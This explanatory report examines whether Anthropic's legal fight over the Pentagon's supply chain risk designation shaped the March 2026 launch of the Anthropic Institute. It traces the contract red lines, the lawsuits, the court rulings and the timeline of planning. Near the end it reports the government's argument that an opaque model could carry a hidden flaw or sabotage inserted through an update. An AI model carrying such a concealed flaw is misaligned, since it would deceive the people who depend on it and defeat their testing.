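# The launch of the Anthropic Institute during Anthropic's lawsuits over its Pentagon blacklisting

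## The Pentagon dispute and the Institute as announced

The Anthropic Institute is a research body inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic announced it on March 11, 2026, with co-founder Jack Clark in charge, to study how powerful AI affects society, the economy and security. Two days earlier, Anthropic had sued the US government for declaring it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, had made the declaration in response to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Several news outlets reported the launch and the lawsuit together, so readers could easily think that one had led to the other.

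The press called the government's treatment of Anthropic a "blacklisting". The word covers several measures taken within a week, which differ greatly in reach: an order from President Trump to federal agencies, an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to military contractors, and two supply chain risk designations under different laws.

### The contract and the red lines

The Pentagon became a direct customer of Anthropic in the summer of 2025. On July 14, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for software agents that could carry out military and office tasks. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million. Later reports, such as one by the German broadcaster DW, described the contract as "worth" that amount, but it was the most the Pentagon could spend, not the amount it had paid.

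Claude was already well established in the military, so the dispute was not over whether Anthropic would work for it at all. Palantir, a data analysis company, had helped build the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was deeply integrated into the system. Anthropic had also loosened its rules for the government. According to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that opened Anthropic's San Francisco suit, the government versions of Claude refuse fewer requests than the civilian ones, and government users, unlike civilian customers, may use the model to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence.

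By Anthropic's account, the dispute began in fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to most of this but kept two exceptions, which became known as its red lines. Later that year, the Pentagon extended the demand to every current and future use of Claude. In early January 2026, Hegseth told his procurement office to write "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. The memorandum applied to all suppliers, which is some evidence that the demand began as general policy rather than as a campaign against Anthropic. By late February, Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying the new network, according to an AP story published by Broadband Breakfast, *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military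 Use the Company's AI* (2026).

On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each of the two exceptions. On surveillance, he argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the law offers too little protection to rely on. The government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is fairly harmless alone, and until recently nobody could have combined them all. AI can now do this automatically for every person. If that is right, a promise to stay within the law does not answer his objection, which is that the law has fallen behind.

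Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, on grounds of reliability. He wrote that current models are not dependable enough for such weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve the models. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous ones used in Ukraine vital, and allowed that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defense. His red line on fully autonomous weapons could therefore in principle lapse as the technology improves.

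The Pentagon argued that Anthropic should not decide how the military used its models. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces in full Hegseth's February 27 post on X, in which he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose and accused the company of trying to strong-arm the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had earlier called the company's limits "not democratic". There is a serious argument that voters and Congress, not a vendor's terms of service, should settle what the armed forces may do. Amodei conceded much of this, accepting that the military makes military decisions and saying that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Hegseth saw a supplier's veto in exceptions that the company considered a description of what it was selling.

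The Pentagon also made the practical argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Both can be true, since Anthropic's statement covers only past missions.

Hegseth also complained about ideology. *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his promise in a January speech at SpaceX that "Department of War AI will not be woke". Anthropic later based much of its lawsuit on remarks like these.

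### From ultimatum to lawsuit

Hegseth and Amodei met on Tuesday, February 24. Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms; an official later said the deadline was 5:01 p.m. Eastern. If Anthropic refused, it could lose its contract. Officials also threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to force it to supply Claude without the safeguards.

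Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. A defender of Hegseth might reply that the Pentagon needed the model but distrusted the seller. That position is coherent, but it fits poorly with a law written to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

The talks continued after the meeting. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Pentagon at one point sent contract language that seemed to grant Anthropic's terms, but Amodei objected, saying it contained escape clauses such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that the department would accept only terms that allowed all lawful use. On Thursday, February 26, Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

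At 3:47 p.m. Eastern on Friday, February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. At 5:14, thirteen minutes after the deadline, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He forbade military contractors to do business with the company but required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, ended its Anthropic contract the same day. The Treasury announced on Monday that it was also dropping Claude.

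The designation was announced on February 27, but published accounts differ on when it became formal. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* gives the date as Thursday, March 5. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that a senior defense official confirmed the designation to reporters that day. But Hegseth's letter with the written determination is dated March 3, and he sent it to the company at 8:48 p.m. Eastern on March 4.

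Two letters arrived that evening. One invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (section 3252), a military procurement law, and the other invoked a provision of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review actions under that FASCSA provision.

For a few days Anthropic was conciliatory. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published on March 5, Amodei (2026) apologized for the tone of an angry internal message that had leaked, called recent talks with the Pentagon productive, and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during a transition. He also wrote that he saw no choice but to go to court.

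Anthropic filed both suits on Monday, March 9, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). The San Francisco complaint names 17 federal agencies, the Executive Office of the President and many officials. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists its five counts: two under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, and one each for retaliation against protected speech, presidential action without legal authority, and denial of due process. Perhaps most tellingly, Anthropic accepted in the complaint that the Pentagon could end its contract and buy from someone else, as long as it followed the law in doing so. The company challenged everything the government had done beyond that. The courts later split. A San Francisco judge struck down the section 3252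 designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in September, according to a Reuters story in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### What a supply chain risk designation does

Congress wrote section 3252 to guard against sabotage. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* defines that risk as the possibility that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system in order to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. A foreign intelligence service hiding a back door in a router would be a clear example. Before using the law, the defense secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials and find in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably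 available. He must also notify the relevant committees of Congress and summarize the risk assessment and the alternatives he considered.

His powers are then limited. He may exclude the supplier from competing for contracts on covered systems and stop a contractor from bringing it in as a subcontractor on them. In practice, a company that writes software for the Pentagon and also runs a commercial business could no longer use Claude in its Pentagon work but could keep using it for everything else.

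Hegseth's order of February 27 went much further, barring any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Inquirer noted that the legal basis for such a broad ban was unclear and that the effect could be disastrous, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic and also supplied the military. Read literally, the order would have made them choose between doing business with Anthropic and supplying the military.

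Anthropic responded that evening in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), telling customers that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the wider ban and that a section 3252 designation could reach only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Anthropic had an interest in reading the law this way, but the text of the statute supports it. The statute authorizes actions only within procurements for national security systems and does not cover a contractor's other business. The formal letter that followed referred to excluding Anthropic from Pentagon procurements and did not repeat the ban on all commerce. In the days before the Institute's launch, customers therefore faced both a fairly narrow designation and a sweeping order that Hegseth had never withdrawn. Dozens of companies wrote to Anthropic to ask what to do, and some asked about their rights to cancel.

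Anthropic also disputed that the law, even in its narrow form, applied to it. The executive branch has elsewhere defined "adversary" as a short list of countries, including China and Russia, and Anthropic argued that an American company with no ties to any of them could not qualify. The company said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. Fortune (2026) quoted a statement calling it "a category error" to use such a tool against a US firm for keeping its safeguards.

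The financial damage was hard to estimate in March because it depended on which version of the ban customers believed. Anthropic said in court filings that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in the near term and billions in the worst case. The dispute also made the company popular. Fortune reported that while Anthropic was losing defense partners, more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, by the company's own count, and that Claude had become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Anything Anthropic announced that month was going to reach a larger and more divided audience than it would have in January.

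### The Institute in its launch post

Anthropic introduced the Institute on its website on Wednesday, March 11. The company wrote that AI progress is accelerating because each improvement helps produce the next, and that extremely powerful systems will arrive far sooner than many people think. It posed several questions for the Institute: how such systems will change jobs and economies, how they might make societies more resilient, which threats they will magnify or create, what "values" they express, and how the public should help companies choose those values. It also asked who should be told if AI systems begin improving AI systems with less and less human help, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and how anyone should govern the result.

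None of these questions is specifically about weapons or government surveillance, though the ones on threats and governance are broad enough to include both.

Most of the Institute was not new. Anthropic formed it from three research teams that it already had and said that it would expand them:

- The Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI models to find the outer limits of what they can do.
- Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in the real world.
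- Economic Research follows the effects of AI on jobs and on the wider economy.

Together they had about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* and Field's launch-day report for The Verge, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*. Clark told Field that he expected the staff to double every year for the foreseeable future. Anthropic was also starting two groups, one on forecasting AI progress and one on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system, and hiring a few analysts to pull the research together and publicize it.

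The post names three founding hires. Matt Botvinick, a resident fellow at Yale Law School and former senior director of research at Google DeepMind, would lead the work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economics professor on leave from the University of Virginia, joined Economic Research to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied the social and economic effects of AI at OpenAI, would connect the economic research with Anthropic's model training. Field added that Hitzig had left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

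Anthropic presented Botvinick's project on "AI and the rule of law" as research on AI and the legal system in general. Nothing in the post connects it to the lawsuits, though somebody who had read about them on Monday might assume a connection. Botvinick's background is in neural computation and AI research, not in litigation or government contracts.

Anthropic promised that the Institute would use information available only to the builders of the most advanced models and report "candidly" on what it learned. It also promised that the Institute would listen to workers and industries facing displacement, among others, and that what it heard would shape both the Institute's research and the company's own decisions. The Institute would remain part of Anthropic, and the post describes no separate board or budget.

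In the same post, Anthropic announced that it was expanding its Public Policy team, which argues for the company's positions before governments. The Institute is supposed to investigate questions Anthropic can't yet answer, while Public Policy works on issues where the company already has positions, which the post lists as model safety and transparency, protection for people who pay electricity bills, infrastructure investment, export controls, and "democratic leadership in AI". Sarah Heck, previously Anthropic's head of external affairs, became head of Public Policy. She had come to the company from Stripe, a financial technology firm, and had earlier worked at the White House National Security Council. The team would open Anthropic's first Washington office in the spring, which Field described as already planned.

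People understandably confused the Institute with Anthropic's Public Policy team. Clark had run Public Policy for more than five years before he took over the Institute, and his move led to both parts of the announcement. The policy team was closer to the Pentagon dispute because it had a Washington office and argued Anthropic's case to governments. A reporter could therefore link the launch to the lawsuits through that team without learning anything about the Institute.

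Anthropic's post did not mention the Pentagon, the designation, the red lines or the lawsuits. Not much follows from the omission. A company might well leave out such a dispute because it had written the announcement months earlier, but it would also have good reason to leave it out if it had hurried the launch to improve its image during a lawsuit.

### Three questions about the dispute's influence

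People who ask whether the dispute "influenced" the launch may mean any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether it caused Anthropic to create the Institute or to announce it when it did, whether it shaped the news coverage, or whether it changed what people thought the Institute was for.

News reports frame an event by choosing which facts to put first and which to connect, and those choices shape what the event appears to be about. The Verge put the "Pentagon blacklist fight" in its headline, while The Decoder described the Institute first and mentioned the lawsuit near the end. Each outlet could have made the same choice whatever Anthropic's motives were. Even if the company had scheduled the launch a year in advance, the Pentagon fight could have dominated every headline.

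It is harder to determine what people thought the Institute was for. Anthropic says it exists to study the effects of powerful AI and tell the public about them. Someone who first heard of it through the lawsuits might instead see it as a public relations defense, a lobbying arm, or further proof that the company means what it says about safety. Headlines cannot show which of these views readers held, or whether they already saw Anthropic that way before the Pentagon dispute. That requires evidence of what people wrote about the Institute and why.

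The lawsuits cannot have given Anthropic the idea for the Institute. Anthropic filed them on a Monday and announced the Institute that Wednesday, and two days is too short to recruit three senior researchers, one of them a professor who had to arrange leave from a university. But the dispute began months before the suits. The Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025, and Hegseth's memorandum came out in early January. If Anthropic conceived the Institute during those months, the dispute may or may not have influenced the decision. Even if it didn't, it could have affected when Anthropic chose to announce the Institute.

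## Whether the launch was planned before the dispute

Anthropic had disclosed part of its March 11 news, the new Washington office, six months earlier. On September 12, 2025, Jack Clark, then the company's head of policy, told Axios that Anthropic would double its Washington staff and open an official office there in 2026 because it had outgrown its coworking space, according to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*. The new office can therefore be explained without the Pentagon dispute.

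But Axios reported nothing about a research institute, and there is much less evidence that Anthropic had also planned the Institute in advance. That evidence consists of a few dated documents, none of which names the Institute before launch day, and Clark's own account, which he gave on launch day and afterwards.

### The Washington expansion

Clark's plans in September looked like the ordinary lobbying of a fast-growing company. The new staff would work on product, policy, and trust and safety. He and Amodei were about to visit members of Congress, including committee heads, to warn them that AI would soon affect their constituents far more than it already did. Clark also wanted a federal law requiring AI companies to disclose how they assess safety and risk. Anthropic had recently endorsed SB 53, a California transparency bill, as the second-best option.

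In March, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* described the company as "tripling its policy team", and Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court* repeated the figure. Someone comparing the two Axios stories could conclude that the blacklisting had led Anthropic to triple the team instead of doubling it.

The September and March figures probably should not be compared, because the September figure counted employees in Washington, some of whom did not work on policy, while the March figure counted the policy team. Field also reported, citing Anthropic, that the policy team had tripled in 2025. If so, that growth was over before Hegseth's memorandum on "any lawful use" came out in January. Perhaps Anthropic meant to triple the team again, but neither report is good evidence that the dispute enlarged the expansion.

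The plan for the office is almost no evidence of when Anthropic planned the Institute. Anthropic announced the two together, and they had the same boss until that day, but the company could have decided on the office in September and thought of the Institute in February.

### Dated traces of the Institute

Several parts of the Institute predate the dispute. The three research teams already existed, and Anthropic already knew Korinek, its new economist. In June 2025, Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* that Korinek was one of ten people on the company's new Economic Advisory Council, where he would advise on research into AI and the labor market.

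Anthropic may have been courting Korinek for a full-time post since the summer, or it may have been able to recruit him quickly in early 2026 because he was already an adviser. His need to arrange leave makes the earlier date more likely, but it is hard to say how much earlier without knowing when he accepted.

Clark had promised more openness a year before the launch. In *8th March 2025*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted him as saying that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright about our views on AI" that year, especially about how fast powerful systems were arriving. Willison added that he tends to ignore such statements from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that Clark's newsletter made him take Clark more seriously. A promise to share views is less than a plan to publish what only the company knows, which is the Institute's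 stated purpose. But the promise makes it hard to argue that the blacklisting gave Anthropic the idea of speaking out.

Anthropic posted the earliest known job advert for the Institute on March 11, the day of the launch, according to a copy on the job site MisuJob (Anthropic, 2026). The advert was for an analyst, at a salary of $295,000 to $345,000, to join what Anthropic called a "new externally-facing function". Suggested projects included bringing experts together to work out what governments might do if rich economies began growing by more than 10% a year, and testing whether AI systems could help regulate AI companies. These projects are specific enough that somebody had clearly thought about the Institute's work by then, but a person who knew the subject could have written the advert in an afternoon, so it does not show how early the planning began.

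The lack of an earlier job advert isn't evidence of haste either. A company that wants to announce something new does not advertise jobs there beforehand, and Anthropic could approach its three founding hires privately. The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), an interview that first aired before the launch, introduced Clark as head of policy. But Anthropic would have kept his old title until the announcement whether it had planned the change for four months or two weeks.

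Based on these documents, Anthropic could have planned the Institute in 2025 or assembled it in early 2026. Choosing between the two depends on how much we believe Clark.

### Clark's account of the timing

Clark told Field that the Institute's debut had been in the works for a while and that he had been thinking about moving into a role like this since November. Both statements are Field's paraphrases. The November date applies only to Clark's thinking about his own job, and "a while" could mean since the summer or since January.

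Some retellings omitted this distinction. Claw Times, a site that covers AI agents, reported that Clark had told The Verge the think tank "had been planned since November". That presents Clark's thoughts about his next job as a company plan, and makes the case for advance planning look considerably stronger than it is.

There are reasons to believe the more modest version. Clark told Field that he was changing roles largely because of the "pace of AI progress". Looking back on 2025, he found that he had spent more time on policy matters such as SB 53 than on AI research and development, which he had wanted to give more attention. The September interview with Axios shows him doing that kind of policy work, so this part of his explanation matches a record from before the launch, and it would make sense even without the Pentagon dispute.

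The account of November can also be partly checked. On 17 November, in *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) told his newsletter readers that he and his wife had recently had a baby and that he was taking paternity leave. He did not mention a new role, but he probably would not have told them about a job he was only considering.

Clark's leave is more useful for explaining why the launch came in March. On June 17, 2026, he said on Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots that he went on leave in November and came back in February, according to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. Anthropic therefore announced the Institute between 11 and 38 days after his return. If the company wanted him to lead it and waited for him to come back, a launch around March was likely regardless of what Hegseth did.

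Less flatteringly, Clark may have returned from leave to find Anthropic in a fight with the Pentagon and hurried to turn a vague idea into an institute. He could have done so because regrouping three existing teams takes much less time than building them. I think the three outside hires make the first explanation more likely, though the dates of his leave are compatible with either.

Clark said on Odd Lots that the whole company "felt and worked differently" when he came back. He and his colleagues found in the data that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code in 2026 as they had from 2021 through 2024. He said the experience inspired the Institute's later research on recursive self-improvement. At least one of the Institute's projects therefore grew partly out of the weeks when the dispute reached a crisis point, but Clark attributes it to what AI was doing inside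 Anthropic.

### Whether the dispute changed the plans

Clark told Field that the dispute had not "directly changed" the planned research agenda, but that it "has affirmed" Anthropic's decision to release more information. He said the last few weeks had shown "how much hunger there is for a larger national conversation" about AI.

A company can only affirm a decision it has already made, so the remark is consistent with the launch having been planned before the dispute. Clark also conceded that the dispute had made Anthropic surer that it should publish more, but he did not say whether that meant publishing sooner or more frankly. The word "directly" leaves open the possibility of indirect effects.

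His claim about the agenda can be partly checked against two documents. Anthropic's launch-day advert listed four areas of work: jobs and the economy, the values and behavior of AI systems, the use of AI to build AI, and the effect of AI on offensive and defensive capabilities. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), published on May 7, lists "economic diffusion", "AI systems in the wild", "AI-driven R&D" and "threats and resilience". These are the same subjects under shorter names, so the agenda did not visibly change during eight weeks of litigation.

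Both documents date from after the blacklisting. They show that the agenda stayed the same once the Institute existed, but Clark was talking about plans he had made earlier. Only a draft from 2025 could properly test his claim.

Anthropic was interested in national security before the dispute, so the advert's reference to "national security and the balance of power" in the fourth area need not reflect the Pentagon's influence. In an interview published on March 27, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Clark told Thompson (2026) that the company had worked for many years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to test how well AI understood nuclear technology. And when Anthropic gave Axios the May agenda in advance, *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026), the resulting story, was about AI building itself.

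Clark has explained the Institute in much the same way ever since. He told Thompson that the technology industry had lost people's trust by promising that its products would do only good, and that the Institute would share more data so that society could prepare for what was coming. He would not discuss details of the talks with the Department of Defense. In August, he told TIME that Anthropic had a duty "to be honest about what we see" (*Jack Clark*, 2026).

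In June, Joe Weisenthal, a host of the podcast Odd Lots, asked Clark, the Institute's founder, whether partisanship had played a role in the government's treatment of Anthropic. Clark answered by describing the philosophy behind the Institute, which was "to tell the whole story about what's happening". When Weisenthal asked again, Clark said that he couldn't speak to it. Clark seems to have found the Institute a convenient way to avoid the question, but the exchange doesn't establish whether the launch was planned before the dispute.

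Clark gave consistent answers over five months, which makes it less likely that he improvised his reasons on launch day. But the answers all come from him, and he has an interest in denying a link to the dispute, because an institute founded to answer the Pentagon would look like public relations. Still, someone determined to deny any connection would not have volunteered that the dispute "has affirmed" the company's decision.

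### When the dispute began

Whether November was before the dispute depends on which of several events marks the dispute's start. The table lists the number of days from each event to the launch, with a range where only the month is known.

| Date | Event | Days before launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Axios reports the plan for a Washington office | 180 |
| September 2025 | News reports describe friction over surveillance uses of Claude | 162–191 |
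| Fall 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" | About 80–170 |
| November 2025 | Clark starts considering a role like this, by his later account | 101–130 |
| November 17, 2025 | Clark tells newsletter readers about his paternity leave | 114 |
| Early January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language for AI contracts | About 60 |
| February 2026 | Clark returns from leave | 11–38 |
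| February 24, 2026 | Hegseth gives Amodei an ultimatum | 15 |
| February 27, 2026 | Trump and Hegseth issue their orders | 12 |
| March 4, 2026 | Hegseth sends the formal designation letters | 7 |
| March 9, 2026 | Anthropic files its lawsuits | 2 |
| March 11, 2026 | Anthropic announces the Institute and advertises for an analyst | 0 |

Clark was considering a new role about three months before the ultimatum and the president's order. Most people who heard about the dispute in March would have dated it from one of those two events. He was also considering the role before January, when Hegseth issued his memorandum and the press reported the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

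The order is much less clear if the dispute began in the fall. Anthropic's complaint dates the Pentagon's first demand to that season but gives no day, so the demand may have come before or after Clark began to consider the role. As head of policy, he was in a good position to know about it. If the dispute began with the friction over surveillance in September, no known evidence of a plan for the Institute predates it. Even the Washington expansion became public that month.

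This overlap is weak evidence that the dispute led to the institute. The fall's talks over terms of use are a poor explanation for an institute that studies jobs and self-improving AI. The events of late February could more easily have prompted a public gesture, but if Clark is right about November, he had been considering the role for about three months by then.

Even if Anthropic had planned the launch before the dispute, it could have brought the date forward to give reporters something else to write about, or kept to a date it had chosen long before. When Field asked about the timing, Clark replied that AI progress "isn't slowing itself down for external events, and neither are we". His answer gives a reason not to postpone the launch but doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the week. The company went ahead on Wednesday even though it must have known by Monday, March 9, that the announcement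 would compete with its lawsuits for news coverage.

The dispute may also have affected the wording of the announcement. In September, Clark's message for Washington was mainly that AI was moving faster than lawmakers realized. In March, his successor, Sarah Heck, told Axios that Anthropic was building a "bipartisan team" because "smart policy can accelerate American innovation and economic growth". Axios added that the company's federal affairs staff included registered lobbyists from both parties. Anthropic had good reason to stress bipartisanship and economic growth because the administration had just called it "woke", but so does any company that opens a Washington office in an election year. Heck was also speaking about the policy team, not the Institute. An early draft of the launch post would be better evidence than either statement.

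## What the court filings and rulings show

At 11:15 p.m. on March 11, the day it announced the Institute, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation while the judges considered the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group of think tanks and writers filed a supporting brief at 12:38 a.m., so they had evidently drafted it beforehand. Anthropic was therefore preparing the emergency motion and the launch at the same time, and it apparently saw no reason to separate them.

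The lawsuits are good evidence of what Anthropic was facing that week and what the Pentagon had against it, but not of why the Institute exists. The judges had to decide whether the blacklisting was lawful, and neither side needed to explain the founding of a research group to win. Judge Rita Lin never mentions the Institute in her 59-page ruling of August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Washington docket lists no brief from the Institute either, though as part of Anthropic it would have had no reason to file its own.

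### The money at stake

In March, Anthropic estimated its losses for 2026 alone at between hundreds of millions and multiple billions of dollars, and dozens of business partners had already contacted it with worries. By the time the San Francisco case was ready for a final decision, Anthropic had counted more than a hundred business customers who had expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with it. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if the full restrictions took effect.

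The damage went beyond military work. One partner, which had a contract with Anthropic worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration project. Several law firms suggested that defense contractors might want to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, because a company seeking an emergency order must persuade the judge that it will suffer serious harm without one. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because she had suspended most of the blacklisting in March, before the growth they described. Her reasoning is fair for the legal restrictions, but the president's insults stayed online throughout, and the growth suggests that the insults alone did not drive many customers away.

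On launch day, Anthropic had a great deal to gain from looking trustworthy, which gave it a motive for a public relations exercise, though not a very specific one. The customers who wrote in wanted to know whether they could keep using Claude without losing government work, and a research group on jobs and self-improving AI could not tell them. Anthropic also had a reason to put off new spending because it feared losing billions, yet Clark was planning to double the Institute's staff every year.

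### Two laws and two courts

Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to FASCSA designations, but as an appeals court it generally cannot hear new lawsuits about anything else, as the legal blog Dorf on Law explained in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). So Anthropic sued separately in San Francisco over Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on commerce with the company, and the section 3252 designation.

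The two laws also describe different dangers. Section 3252 is about sabotage by an "adversary", while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function to the government. A supplier that openly restricts its own product fits the first description poorly but could fit the second. This difference largely explains why Anthropic won one case and lost the other. It also meant that the company had to win both cases to remove the label.

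### The San Francisco case

In her first ruling, on March 26, fifteen days after the launch, Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a disputed action until the court decides the case. Her opinion, which the forum LessWrong republished as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, found the government's measures "likely unlawful" and mentioned the harm to open discussion of AI safety. Her main evidence of retaliation came from the Pentagon's own records, which included a complaint about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". She wrote that punishing a company for bringing public scrutiny to a government contract was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

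The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another company by ordinary means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The complaint about the press comes from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was also the official negotiating the contract. The memorandum is the only risk analysis behind the section 3252 designation. Michael dated it March 2, the first business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. He wrote that Anthropic had turned from a manageable business problem into an "unacceptable national security threat" because it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions, exploited the talks for its own public relations, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also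 cited its leaders' questions about how the military was using Claude during active operations.

Most of these complaints concern a contract rather than speech, so the memorandum does not by itself prove retaliation. Lin found little support for them, however. The "approval role" complaint went back to a meeting on December 4, 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic said there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. A commander could reasonably object to calling a software company during an operation, which is a reason to reject the term but no sign that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

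The complaint about active operations rested on one remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a contractor. According to press reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

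#### The retaliation ruling

On August 27, Lin replaced her provisional view with a final one. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

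The Pentagon's lawyers wrote that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. They pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished and was blacklisted only after it refused to drop its restrictions. They also asked why the Pentagon would have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if it had been angry about them.

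Lin gave two main reasons for rejecting this. First, the government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that the company could not have avoided the blacklisting by signing on February 27. This is probably the weakest step in her reasoning, because the Pentagon could have believed that months of resistance had shown Anthropic to be untrustworthy, and that signing under threat would not restore trust.

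Her second reason was the Pentagon's history with Anthropic. The company's restrictions had been in force for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had praised its work and, after 18 months of vetting, given it a Top Secret facility clearance. The private emails between Amodei and Michael were respectful. Nobody in the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern until the argument became public, and the government announced its measures the day after Amodei published his refusal.

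The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because that day was also the deadline Hegseth had set, so a government that cared only about the contract would have acted the same afternoon. The government's actions are more revealing than their timing. Ending the contract would have dealt with the refusal, but Trump and Hegseth went much further and attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling." On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had been negotiating quietly while making a public example of the company.

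She took the government's interest in Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April for defensive cybersecurity work, as further evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. White House officials discussed working with the company on the model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would want the newest model from a company it suspected of sabotage.

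#### The Pentagon's argument about trust

The Pentagon's case for the designation changed during the lawsuit. In a declaration of March 17, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it and cannot see what the military asks it. It can change the model only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

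The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might sabotage a future version of its model. Its lawyers said that AI models are opaque and testing might miss a hidden flaw, so the military has to trust whoever trains them. They said it could not trust a company that had moral objections to some military work and had criticized the Pentagon in public. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could hide something in an update. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin thought Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had asked questions and argued in public, and that doing so did not make it an adversary of the United States.

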